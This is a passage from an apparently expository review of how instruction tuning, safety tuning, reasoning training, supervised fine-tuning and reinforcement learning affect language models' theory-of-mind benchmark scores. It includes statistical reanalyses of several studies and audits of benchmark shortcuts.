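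No base model matched the children overall, but several of the larger instruction-tuned models did, and GPT-4 scored well above the children. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rewards cooperative communication, which requires attention to what the other person knows and wants. They compare this to the way children learn from the reactions of people around them.

The comparison with children is less demanding than it sounds, because the children averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order Sally-Anne test and 0.23 on the second-order one. They had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them. The base models also had different prompts from the tuned models. They had to complete sentences, and they received the correct answer to a Sally-Anne question before having to explain it. Van Duijn and colleagues thought that the format and length of the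 prompts might still have lowered the base models' scores.

Hu and colleagues object that the two groups contained different models. The tuned models included the largest in the study, so their lead could be due to size or design. Only Falcon, with 7 billion weights, was tested both with and without tuning, and its results give the theory little support. Tuned Falcon failed every second-order Sally-Anne question, while the base version did about as well as the children on the most heavily rewritten second-order story.

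Hu and colleagues also discuss how tuning for cooperation could do harm. The altered stories with a transparent container also mention a misleading label. A cooperative reader assumes the writer mentioned the label for a reason, and so may give it too much weight.

Later work has largely addressed the objection about model families. Trott and colleagues and Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested base and tuned versions from the same families on the same passages, and the Olmo2 checkpoints allow a comparison of a single model before and after tuning. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) covered the widest range of tests. It tested 48 models from seven families on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 datasets on pragmatics, which is understanding meaning that depends on context, such as irony and hints. Its regression accounts for differences in model family and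 size.

| Study | What counts as one observation | Effect of instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trott and colleagues | One model's average over 192 passages (41 models) | Not significant |
| Kouwenhoven and colleagues | One answer (17 models, 192 passages each) | 0.33 in log-odds (95% interval 0.07 to 0.57) |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | One model's average on one dataset (48 models, 38 datasets) | 0.11 in log-odds (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) |

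For a model scoring near 50%, the effects in the last two rows amount to about 8 and 3 percentage points. Both intervals are probably too narrow. Kouwenhoven and colleagues allow for differences between families but treat answers to different versions of the same story as independent. Tsvilodub and colleagues allow for some datasets being harder than others, but not for some models being unusually good on all of them. Their estimate also combines theory of mind with pragmatics and groups several kinds of tuning together, so the effect on theory of mind alone could be larger or smaller.

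Trott and colleagues used the model as the unit of analysis, which is right for a claim about models in general, but their test could easily miss an effect of 3 points. It treated each base model and its tuned version as unrelated. Comparing each base model with its own tuned version would have removed much of the variation between models, just as pairing results by question removes variation between questions.

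The three results are therefore consistent with a modest average benefit from instruction tuning. Model size matters more than tuning. In the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, medium models beat small ones by 0.26 in log-odds, and large ones beat medium ones by 0.20. For a model near 50%, the total gain from small to large is about 11 percentage points, roughly four times the effect of tuning. Much of the gap in 2023 therefore probably came from the size of the models and the way they were prompted.

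Models that score higher on theory of mind also tend to score higher on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68 between average accuracies across the 48 models. The correlation is highly significant when each model counts as one observation, though models from the same family are not fully independent. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of grammar and basic inference did. This is consistent with the two skills sharing some mechanisms, but general training could also improve each separately.

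### Safety tuning

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to avoid claiming that they are conscious or have feelings. In people, attributing mental states to oneself is closely tied to attributing them to others. Training a model to deny having a mind might therefore damage its theory of mind.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested whether safety tuning impairs theory of mind by suppressing its effect in three finished models, Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The models then attributed more of a mind to themselves, by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If safety tuning had been impairing theory of mind, their theory-of-mind scores should also have risen, but these did not change significantly on any of the three tests. One test, MoToMQA, uses true-or-false statements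 about what characters think, with up to six orders of nested mental states.

| Test | Number of questions | Change without the effect of safety tuning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | 70 | +2.4 points | −5.0 to 9.7 |
| Hi-ToM | 200 | −4.2 points | −9.1 to 0.8 |
| SimpleToM | 400 | +0.8 points | −2.4 to 3.9 |

The intervals come from the published standard errors. Kim and colleagues treated each combination of a model and a question as a separate cluster, so the tests generalise to similar questions for these three models, not to other models. The MoToMQA result is too imprecise to be very useful, since safety tuning could have lowered scores by almost 10 points. The Hi-ToM result is evidence against a loss of more than about 1 point, and if anything suggests that safety tuning helped. But when the models answered without reasoning first, the Hi-ToM change was +2.0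 points instead of −4.2. Neither change is significant, and the switch in sign suggests that both are mostly noise.

A second study, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), found changes of −1.4 points on MoToMQA (p = 0.54) and +0.2 on Hi-ToM (p = 0.87). The p-value for Hi-ToM implies a standard error of about 1 point and a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 2. This is the best evidence so far that safety tuning has little effect on theory of mind. However, neither experiment compared models trained with and without safety tuning, and suppressing its effect in a finished model may not have the same effect as training the model without it.

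### General reasoning training

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer, mostly on problems with checkable solutions, such as math and programming problems. Reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions is different because it rewards the skill being tested.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn compared Anthropic's Claude with extended reasoning on and off. Claude scored perfectly on Sally-Anne stories either way, and reasoning made hardly any difference on the test of lies, jokes and sarcasm. On the stories with nested mental states, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without.

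The largest difference was on 14 new questions based on altered versions of classic tasks, where Claude earned 71% of the available marks with reasoning and 50% without. The paper gives no significance test, but its results are detailed enough to run one. Reasoning raised the mark on six questions and lowered it on none, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 if the questions are treated as independent. But the questions come in pairs that share an alteration. When each pair is treated as a single result, four pairs improved and none got worse, which gives a p-value of about 0.13.

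Switching reasoning off does not undo the training behind it, so the comparison can't isolate what the training contributed. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that their work cannot quantify this effect. They suggest comparing reasoning models with their base models where developers have released both.

Their paper also includes results from a 2025 study by Kim, Sclar and others on several benchmarks, including a reworded version of ToMi. GPT-4o is the only model in the table without reasoning training. "Effort" is a setting for how long a model reasons.

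| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

More reasoning raised o3-mini's false-belief score by 37 points and lowered its true-belief score by the same amount, so its average did not change. OpenAI's o1, however, improved on true-belief questions when it reasoned for longer, from 37% to 49%. On FANToM's strictest measure, GPT-4o scored 11.1%, o1-preview 44.4% and DeepSeek-R1 37.9%, but o3-mini scored at most 1.9%. These models differ in much more than their reasoning training, so the gaps in their scores can't be attributed to it.

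Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their 17 models. Reasoning models did better than base models overall, by 0.74 in log-odds, though the 95% interval is wide (0.10 to 1.39). The advantage was mostly on false-belief passages that contain "thinks". Reasoning training lowered accuracy on false-belief passages without the word and on true-belief passages. The unit of analysis is again a single answer, so the interval does not fully reflect how much the result might change with a different set of reasoning models.

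## Supervised fine-tuning on generated stories

Supervised fine-tuning on theory of mind usually takes thousands of stories with questions and correct answers. Language models can write the stories, but they make mistakes about which character knows what. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with ExploreToM, a program that works out the answers from explicit rules and leaves only the setting and the wording to a language model.

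### How the program builds a story

A language model first proposes a setting, with names, rooms, an object, containers and topics of conversation. The program then assembles a plot from a fixed list of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object, change it (such as by salting an apple), tell others a fact privately or publicly, or chat about a topic. Two modifiers let a character watch an action secretly or miss it because they are distracted.

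Every action has hand-written rules for updating three records: what is true, what each character believes, and what each character thinks the others believe. If Beth leaves the kitchen, everyone in the kitchen learns she has gone and assumes the others there know too. Characters elsewhere still believe she is in the kitchen. The program takes the answers to its questions from these records.

In one example, David and Sarah enter a study. Sarah puts a prototype in a filing cabinet, and David leaves. Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest. Sarah and Mark now believe it is in the chest, while David still believes it is in the cabinet. GPT-4o answered correctly for David, but it also answered "filing cabinet" for Sarah, who had seen the move.

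Random plots rarely need this kind of tracking. When Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random from ToMi's three actions (entering, leaving and moving an object), only 5% to 9% of the questions had an answer that differed from reality. The program therefore searches for plots that a chosen model gets wrong. It extends a story a few actions at a time, puts the questions to the model, and gives each unfinished story $s$ the score

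$$f(s) = g(s) + 0.1\,(1 - q(s)).$$

Here $g$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and $q$ is the share of 50 random continuations that would meet the researchers' requirements, such as the number of characters. Stories with lower scores come first. For example, if the model gets 40% right on a story and half of the continuations qualify, the story scores 0.45, so it comes before one with 50% accuracy whose continuations all qualify, which scores 0.50. This technique, A* search, produced stories only 2 points harder than those found by generating many plots and keeping the hardest, though the A* stories were also shorter.

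Finally, a language model rewrites the plot as prose, one action at a time, and a language model judge rejects versions that change what any character knows. Sclar and colleagues had a person answer 100 questions about bare plots and 100 about rewritten stories. The person agreed with the program's answers on 99% of the plot questions and 89% of the story questions, so perhaps one in ten of the program's answers for rewritten stories is doubtful.

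### What the training changed

Sclar and colleagues made ExploreToM-8B by training Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 examples, updating all of its weights. The examples mixed bare plots with rewritten stories and included every kind of action, but no secret watching or distraction. The team tested the model on five theory-of-mind benchmarks, on MMLU, and on Multi3WOZ, which measures whether a model keeps track of what a user has asked for.

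The paper does not report how many questions each evaluation used. The z-scores below are calculated as if each evaluation used the whole benchmark, except for ToMi, where the calculation uses the 1,000 questions from the SimToM experiments. They come from unpaired tests that treat every question as independent.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points | Assumed questions | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
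| ToMi | 68% | 95% | +27 | 1,000 | 16.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% | +29 | 600 | 10.6 |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% | +6 | 5,000 | 7.3 |
| OpenToM (F1 score) | 39 | 46 | +7 | 13,708 | about 12 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% | −0.1 | | |
| MMLU | 69% | 67% | −2 | 14,042 | −3.6 |
| Multi3WOZ | 96% | 96% | 0 | | |

Chance in the selection of questions cannot explain the gain on ToMi, which would have a z-score of 5 even with 100 questions. Hi-ToM has five questions per story, but its gain would still have a z-score of 4.7 if each of the 120 stories counted as a single observation. The gain on BigToM is less certain. Its 5,000 questions come from 200 templates, and in the worst case, where the answers to all the questions from one template are either all correct or all incorrect, the z-score would drop to 1.5. The same worst case would reduce the z-score for OpenToM to about 2.6.

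FANToM's scores are so close to zero that they must come from a very strict measure, probably the one that requires a right answer in every format. Such a measure could miss a sizeable change on individual questions. Sclar and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the conversations, which can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the training examples had at most 300.

They describe the loss on MMLU as small and expect mixing in other kinds of training data to reduce it. But a loss of 2 points on 14,042 questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

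The gains are largest on the benchmarks that most resemble the training data. ToMi's three actions are all on ExploreToM's list, so the training data included ToMi's type of story, though its questions were held out. Hi-ToM adds only characters telling each other where the object is. Language models wrote the stories and conversations in the other three benchmarks, where the gains were 6 points, 7 points and zero.

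The content of the stories mattered, not just practice with the question format. Sclar and colleagues trained five more models on 85,000 examples each, varying the share of stories in which at least one answer depended on whose mind the question was about. The models needed a large share of such stories to do well on ToMi. They could still have learned a pattern in how the stories were generated instead of a general way to track beliefs.

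### Small models with perfect scores

Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, argue that many theory-of-mind datasets contain patterns that people overlook and models exploit. They call any check for such patterns "machine validation". One check is to fine-tune a small, simple model on part of the dataset and test it on the rest. If the model does unexpectedly well, the dataset probably contains such a pattern or is just easy.

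Soubki and Rambow surveyed 16 papers that introduced theory-of-mind datasets. Almost all had looked for problems that a person could spot, but only six had examined the finished data for patterns that only a machine might exploit. In five of the 16, a model beat people on at least one measure, though for SimpleToM this is Soubki and Rambow's guess because the paper gives no human score. None of these five papers had examined the data for machine-exploitable patterns. The association is suggestive, but with only 16 papers it is not statistically significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09).

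Their fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence. They trained each of three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base) on four datasets and averaged the results. The models have between 110 and 248 million weights, at most about a thirtieth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the datasets are described above, and the fourth, Common-ToM, consists of questions about real spoken conversations.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Average accuracy of the small models |
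|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Awareness | 100% |
| SimpleToM | Judgment | 100% |
| SimpleToM | Behaviour | 96.6% |
| BigToM | Initial belief not stated | 96.7% |
| BigToM | Initial belief stated | 92.8% |
| FANToM | Yes or no | 65.8% |
| FANToM | Two options | 49.3% |
| Common-ToM | All | 61.3% |

A model can get a perfect score on SimpleToM's awareness questions by always answering "no", but not on BigToM, which has both true and false beliefs. Some of the near-perfect score on BigToM may still come from overlap between training and test questions. Soubki and Rambow kept each SimpleToM scenario entirely in either the training set or the test set, but they don't mention doing the same for BigToM's templates, each of which is shared by about 25 questions.

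These results cast doubt on gains measured by training on a benchmark and testing on other questions from it. After such training, GPT-2 scored 96.8% on SimpleToM's behaviour questions, nearly double GPT-4o's score with a plain prompt. That does not show that GPT-2 understands the shoppers in the stories better than GPT-4o does, and a larger model's gain from the same training would be suspect for the same reason.

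The objection is weaker for ExploreToM-8B, because its training stories came from a different source. It would have had to learn a shortcut from ExploreToM that also works on BigToM, and its modest 81% on BigToM suggests that it did not learn the one the small models used. Soubki and Rambow did not run their check on ToMi or Hi-ToM, where the gains were largest. They point out that a high baseline doesn't identify the pattern that produced it, and that a low baseline doesn't show that a dataset has no such pattern.

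FANToM illustrates the last point. The small models did no better than guessing on its two-option questions, yet *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found simple rules that work on parts of it. For questions like "Does this person know…?", answering "yes" whenever the person's name appears in the relevant part of the conversation was right 85% of the time. Soubki and Rambow's models read at most 512 tokens, so they may have missed much of the longer conversations.

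### Rules that solve the benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues tested eight datasets directly for shortcuts. They showed a language model a small sample of questions from each dataset and asked it for rules that might predict the answers. They wrote each rule as a short program and ran it on other questions. A dataset failed if a rule beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 points. It also failed if surface features of the text, such as the length of an option, were too closely associated with the right answer. ExploreToM, ToMi, Hi-ToM and FANToM failed, while OpenToM, ToMATO and two datasets with video passed.

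Most Hi-ToM questions can be answered by finding the first person named in the question and giving the object's location when that person left. This rule ignores everyone else named in the question, yet it scored 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. ExploreToM-8B scored 59%, so it cannot have been applying the rule consistently.

Two rules together scored 87% on ExploreToM itself. One answers questions that ask for a room with the only or most prominent room in the story, and the other answers questions that ask for a container with the last container mentioned. Adding a third rule for questions about the beginning of the story raised the score to 91%.

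Some of these rules are valid methods. Naming the last container, for example, is the correct way to answer questions about where the object is now. Zhong and colleagues also count ToMi as flawed partly because two rules answer its questions about the object's real and original locations, but those are control questions that don't involve beliefs. The success of such rules mostly shows that many questions in these datasets don't test theory of mind. Sclar and colleagues had found the same in their own data, where the answers to about half of the questions don't depend on whose mind the question is about.

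### Fine-tuned models on altered stories

Before ExploreToM, researchers had already seen fine-tuned models fail outside the template they were trained on. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Curie, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, on 6,000 ToMi examples, after which it scored 98.5% on ToMi. They also wrote three new kinds of story, 100 of each, using only ToMi's actions and phrasing.

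| New kind of story | Curie, untrained | Curie, fine-tuned on ToMi |
|---|---|---|
| Two false-belief episodes joined together | 37% | 51% |
| Three characters who all play a part | 39% | 68% |
| One object moved repeatedly among four containers | 57% | 32% |

All three scores are far below 98.5%, which is strong evidence of overfitting. Training still raised the score on two of the three kinds of story, by 14 and 29 points, but lowered it on the third by 25 points. If each story counts as one observation, the z-scores of these changes are 2.0, 4.3 and −3.7. So what the model learned helped it on some new plots and hurt it on others. Rewording the original ToMi stories lowered its score on false-belief questions by 40 points and hardly affected its scores on other questions.

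ToMi's answers also follow conventions that a model can learn only from the data. In one story, Oliver and Ethan are in a front yard with an object in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of the 20 people asked agreed with ToMi's answer that Ethan would still expect it to be in the basket. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% agreed, presumably because a pantry is likely to be in the kitchen, where Ethan now is. A model that scores close to 100% on such questions has learned to give ToMi's answer even when most people disagree with it.

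In 2023, Sclar and colleagues concluded that supervised training was the wrong approach. They proposed SymbolicToM, which needs no training and builds a graph of each character's beliefs. GPT-4 with SymbolicToM scored 100% on all three kinds of altered story. Sclar later led ExploreToM, which was meant to supply the variety that ToMi lacks. ExploreToM-8B kept its high accuracy on stories with more characters and more actions than it had seen in training, but those stories came from the same generator. Sclar and colleagues did not test it on the altered stories from 2023.

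### Results on other held-out tests

Zhong and colleagues repeated the central experiment with a different model and got the opposite result. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM as a comparison for reinforcement learning. Its accuracy, averaged over three training runs, rose from 62.0% to 95.8% on ExploreToM but fell from 43.6% to 34.2% on Hi-ToM. A smaller Qwen model lost 6 points on Hi-ToM.

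If the evaluation used all 600 Hi-ToM questions, the loss of 9.4 points has a z-score of −3.4, or about −2.3 after allowing for a correlation of 0.3 between questions about the same story. Both this loss and Llama's gain of 29 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The two experiments used different models and training details, and perhaps selected examples differently. Nobody has tested which difference matters, so the gain on Hi-ToM so far shows only that one trained model improved, not that training on ExploreToM's stories helps in general.

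Fine-tuning on a dataset that passed the audit still did not reliably improve scores on other datasets. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 2,800 OpenToM questions, its score on new OpenToM questions rose from 46.4% to 83.1%. Its ToMATO score fell from 67.5% to 56.8%, a loss of about five standard errors even if the test had only 1,000 questions. Its ExploreToM score rose by 1.5 points, which would not be statistically significant on a test of that size.

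The researchers also had GPT-5 change a few words in OpenToM stories so that the right answer flipped, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On these altered stories, accuracy dropped to 66.0% for the fine-tuned model, compared with 46.0% without fine-tuning, so the advantage from fine-tuning shrank from 38 points to 20. For a model trained and tested on ToMATO, it shrank from 19 points to 6.

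*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on simulated conversations instead of stories. GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the assistant. The simulation kept a written record of the user's beliefs, goals and mood, which the assistant could read. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on 8,244 examples of the assistant's replies and of questions about the users. During training, these models saw the conversations but not the record.

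None of the training examples came from ToMi or BigToM, and a search found no runs of 13 words or word pieces shared with either test. The table shows the change in points on each test, with z-scores in brackets. The z-scores assume 1,000 ToMi questions and 200 pairs of BigToM stories per task, since the paper doesn't report test sizes. A BigToM pair counted as correct only if the model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief versions correctly.

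| Model | ToMi | BigToM, beliefs | BigToM, actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.8 (1.0) | +13.0 (2.7) | +7.5 (1.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.0 (3.3) | +24.8 (5.6) | +17.8 (3.6) |
| OLMo-3-7B | +2.2 (1.2) | −8.2 (−1.9) | −7.0 (−1.4) |

On these assumptions, four of the nine changes are significant after Holm's correction, three of them for Llama. OLMo's losses are not significant on their own. But the gap between Llama's gain and OLMo's loss on beliefs is 33 points, more than five standard errors, so the same examples affected the two models differently. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the models' earlier training, the settings or the way the test was run.

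Part of Llama's gain may come from practice at answering questions. Its average over the three tests rose from 40.5% to 52.3% after training on only the questions and answers, to 46.3% after training on only the conversations, and to 57.1% after training on both. The conversations contain no multiple-choice questions, so the 5.8-point gain from them alone is better evidence that something about understanding users carried over to the stories.

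## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning on the same stories

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both need stories, questions and correct answers, so researchers can train one copy of a model with each method on the same data and compare them. Three studies have done this for theory of mind, and their results conflict on which method works better.

### One training step on one question

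All three studies used GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Suppose a model reads the story about Sally's marble and has to reply with an if-then rule followed by an answer. It writes eight replies, and a program gives each one a reward. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026), a reply gains 0.5 for the right format or loses 0.5 for the wrong one, and gains 2 for a right answer or loses 2 for a wrong one.

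| Number of replies | Format | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Basket | 2.5 | 1.98 |
| 1 | Wrong (the rule has no "if") | Basket | 1.5 | 1.37 |
| 5 | Right | Box | −1.5 | −0.46 |
| 1 | Wrong (the rule has no "if") | Box | −2.5 | −1.07 |

The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 1.64. The advantage of reply $i$ is its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations:

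$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

For the first reply, this is $(2.5 + 0.75)/1.64 = 1.98$. Training then changes the weights to increase the average over the eight replies of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of the reply under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the first reply contributes 1.98 before the update and 2.38 once it has become 20% more likely. Making it more likely still adds nothing, so a single lucky reply can't change the model too much in one step. For the replies with a negative advantage, the benefit stops once they have become 20% less likely. *DeepSeekMath* applies the formula to each token separately and subtracts a penalty for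 drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the rule makes sense, so a nonsensical rule followed by "basket" earns as much as a good one. If all eight answers are wrong but the replies differ in format, the model learns only about format. SFT would raise the probability of "basket" even if the model had never produced that answer.

### Similar scores with and without reasoning

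Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained five versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. One of the two largest, 7B-1M, can read up to a million tokens at once. Of the 3,200 training questions, 2,000 came from Hi-ToM's story generator and 1,200 from ExploreToM. They trained one copy of each model with GRPO to reason before answering, and another with SFT to give only the answer.

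The tests included the 600 original Hi-ToM questions, 600 fourth-order questions from the same generator, and ToMi. The training questions went only up to the third order. Each cell below gives the score without training, with RL and with SFT.

| Model | Hi-ToM | Fourth-order questions | ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.3%, 70.8%, 81.0% | 23.8%, 85.8%, 88.2% | 29.4%, 54.3%, 77.8% |
| 1.5B | 40.7%, 79.2%, 80.5% | 25.2%, 89.3%, 86.2% | 54.1%, 75.9%, 76.3% |
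| 3B | 39.2%, 81.2%, 87.0% | 27.5%, 88.2%, 92.7% | 47.8%, 80.2%, 79.6% |
| 7B | 52.2%, 83.3%, 87.3% | 28.8%, 82.8%, 94.0% | 54.7%, 74.0%, 80.9% |
| 7B-1M | 40.7%, 84.5%, 86.5% | 17.8%, 94.5%, 93.7% | 54.9%, 81.1%, 81.1% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both produced gains far too large to be due to chance. On Hi-ToM, the 7B-1M model scored 84.5% with RL and 86.5% with SFT, but the difference is not significant (unpaired z = 1.0). Across all five test sets, which include Hi-ToM and two versions of ExploreToM, SFT scored higher in 18 of 25 comparisons.

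Some of these differences are much larger than 2 points, but Lu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, and their results suggest that runs can vary a lot. When they fine-tuned the 7B-1M model on 800, 1,600 and 3,200 questions, it scored 80.5%, 68.0% and 86.5% on Hi-ToM. More data would not normally lower the score by 12.5 points, and the drop is about five standard errors, which is too large to come from the choice of test questions. Chance in training or unsuitable settings are more likely causes, and either could easily hide or create a 2-point gap between methods.

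The fourth-order results are also odd. All five untrained models did worse on these questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole, as expected, but nine of the ten trained models did better on them. One possible reason is that a fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so the first character to leave the room is usually among them. In the simplest stories, a model could then often answer correctly by naming where the object was when that character left.

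### What the models wrote before answering

After RL, the 1.5B model's replies were 88% shorter and its Hi-ToM score had almost doubled. In response to one fourth-order question about a tomato, the 0.5B model wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, and then gave the right answer. That answer was also where the tomato actually ended up, so the model could have answered correctly without considering anyone's beliefs. By contrast, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a far larger model's replies grew longer as its accuracy rose during training on subjects such as mathematics and programming.

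The 7B models continued to write full explanations. GPT-4.1 rated the models' reasoning for logic and factual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The 7B-1M model's average rose from 0.52 to 0.72, and the 3B model's rose from 0.42 to 0.60, even though the 3B model's replies became shorter. But the 3B model's reasoning and answers didn't always agree. In one ToMi story, Emily moves a pumpkin while Ava is out. The model stated that the story mentioned no move, but then correctly predicted where Emily thinks Ava will search.

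Lu and colleagues also pasted the models' reasoning into prompts for GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy on the fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8% with the 7B-1M model's reasoning, and to 76.2% with the 3B model's. The last sentence of the reasoning often contains the answer, so they repeated the test without that sentence, and accuracy was 77.3% with the 7B-1M model's reasoning and 55.8% with the 3B model's. Removing the last sentence only partly guards against giving away the answer, because in the example they print from the 7B-1M model, the right container also appears several times earlier.

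On 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the five models scored between 0.3 and 2.8 points lower after RL, but none of these losses is statistically significant. After SFT, their scores fell close to zero. Lu and colleagues did not investigate the cause. SFT had taught the models to reply with a word or two, so they may have stopped working through problems, or stopped putting the answer where the scoring program checks for it.

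A greater loss of other skills under SFT would fit earlier research. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) cites a study in which SFT caused more forgetting than RL. The proposed explanation is that RL trains on the model's own outputs, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, however, SFT also used a learning rate 20 times as high as RL's. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, so SFT with a lower rate might have done less damage.

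### What the equal scores imply about the benchmarks

Lu and colleagues infer that these benchmarks may not require explicit, human-like reasoning about minds. Their evidence is that a model trained to reason in writing had no clear advantage over one that answered at once, and a model that wrote nonsense did not fail. They suggest that the models may instead have learned patterns left by the programs that generate the stories.

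This shows that a model can score well without writing out its reasoning. The model could still be tracking beliefs in its internal calculations, just as people can say at once where Sally will look. The stronger claim, that the models rely on patterns in the stories, needs evidence of such patterns. Zhong and colleagues later supplied some with their simple rules for Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, the two sources of Lu and colleagues' training data.

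### Rewarding an if-then rule

SimpleToM found that models are better at inferring what a person believes than at predicting what that person will do. To try to close this gap, Oh and colleagues had models write a short rule linking the belief to the action before answering. For the story in which a coworker secretly swaps Noor's oat milk, the rule might be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it to make the latte.

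The researchers trained five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from four benchmarks and tested them on other questions from the same benchmarks. The test stories were therefore of the same kind as the training stories. The table shows average scores for the five models.

| Method | Hi-ToM | ToMi | BigToM | OpenToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.5% | 47.8% | 62.8% | 52.0% | 45.5% |
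| Untrained, with a prompt asking for a rule | 27.8% | 49.8% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 52.4% |
| SFT on answers | 32.0% | 74.0% | 82.5% | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| SFT on rules and answers | 31.3% | 60.6% | 84.0% | 69.6% | 61.4% |
| GRPO with free-form reasoning | 35.3% | 71.4% | 87.2% | 74.1% | 67.0% |
| GRPO with rules | 47.0% | 82.6% | 91.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% |

GRPO with free-form reasoning and SFT on answers scored almost the same, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment. When Oh and colleagues repeated the work with three Llama models, the two methods averaged 67.3% and 66.7%, respectively. GRPO with rules scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of Llama model and benchmark.

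SFT on rules did worse than SFT on answers alone. The training loss adds up the errors on every token, and a rule has many more tokens than an answer, so most of the training went into imitating the rule's wording. The rules were also imperfect. GPT-5 mini wrote them without seeing the answers, and it answered only 74% of the Hi-ToM training questions correctly when using its own rules.

GRPO with rules beat free-form GRPO by an average of 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 6.18 to 8.35). Oh and colleagues trained every model with three random seeds, and the interval is as wide as one calculated from the three seeds' average leads. It therefore includes uncertainty from variation between training runs, but not from the choice of test questions.

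The test sets had 180 questions for Hi-ToM, 416 for OpenToM, 473 for ToMi and 950 for BigToM. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the choice of questions adds a standard error of 0.5 to 1.2 points to the average lead, depending on how similarly the five models respond to the same question. Even at 1.2 points, the interval would run from about 5 to 10 points, so the average lead would still be clearly significant. The leads of individual models are less certain. On Hi-ToM, the 7B model's lead of 11.3 points has an unpaired standard error of 5.2 (z = 2.2), and accounting for questions that share a story would increase that error.

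A bigger problem is that only the rules version of GRPO started with a warm-up, a short round of SFT on rules written by GPT-5 mini, using up to 100 examples per benchmark. When Oh and colleagues removed the warm-up, the rules version's lead over free-form GRPO shrank to 0.84 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a comparison that seems to use a single seed. The warm-up added the other 5.95 points, either on its own or in combination with the rules. Testing free-form GRPO with a warm-up would separate these two explanations.

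The gains also don't fit the original idea very well. Oh and colleagues chose BigToM partly because it tests the step from belief to action, but the lead over free-form GRPO was only 4 points there, compared with more than 11 on Hi-ToM and ToMi. The larger models already scored above 90% on BigToM, which left little room for improvement. They did not test on SimpleToM, where the gap between belief and action is much wider. On OpenToM, SFT on answers had the highest average because the two smallest models stayed near 54% with GRPO and rules, little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions.

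Small models again scored well while writing nonsensical rules. One rule from the 0.5B model was that if Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket. When Oh and colleagues added the models' rules to GPT-4o-mini's prompts, rules from the two smallest models lowered its accuracy, whereas rules from larger models usually raised it. Even the 14B model's rules could contradict the story. One relied on Benjamin never having entered the cellar, although he enters it in the story's first sentence.

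### Training on stories without obvious shortcuts

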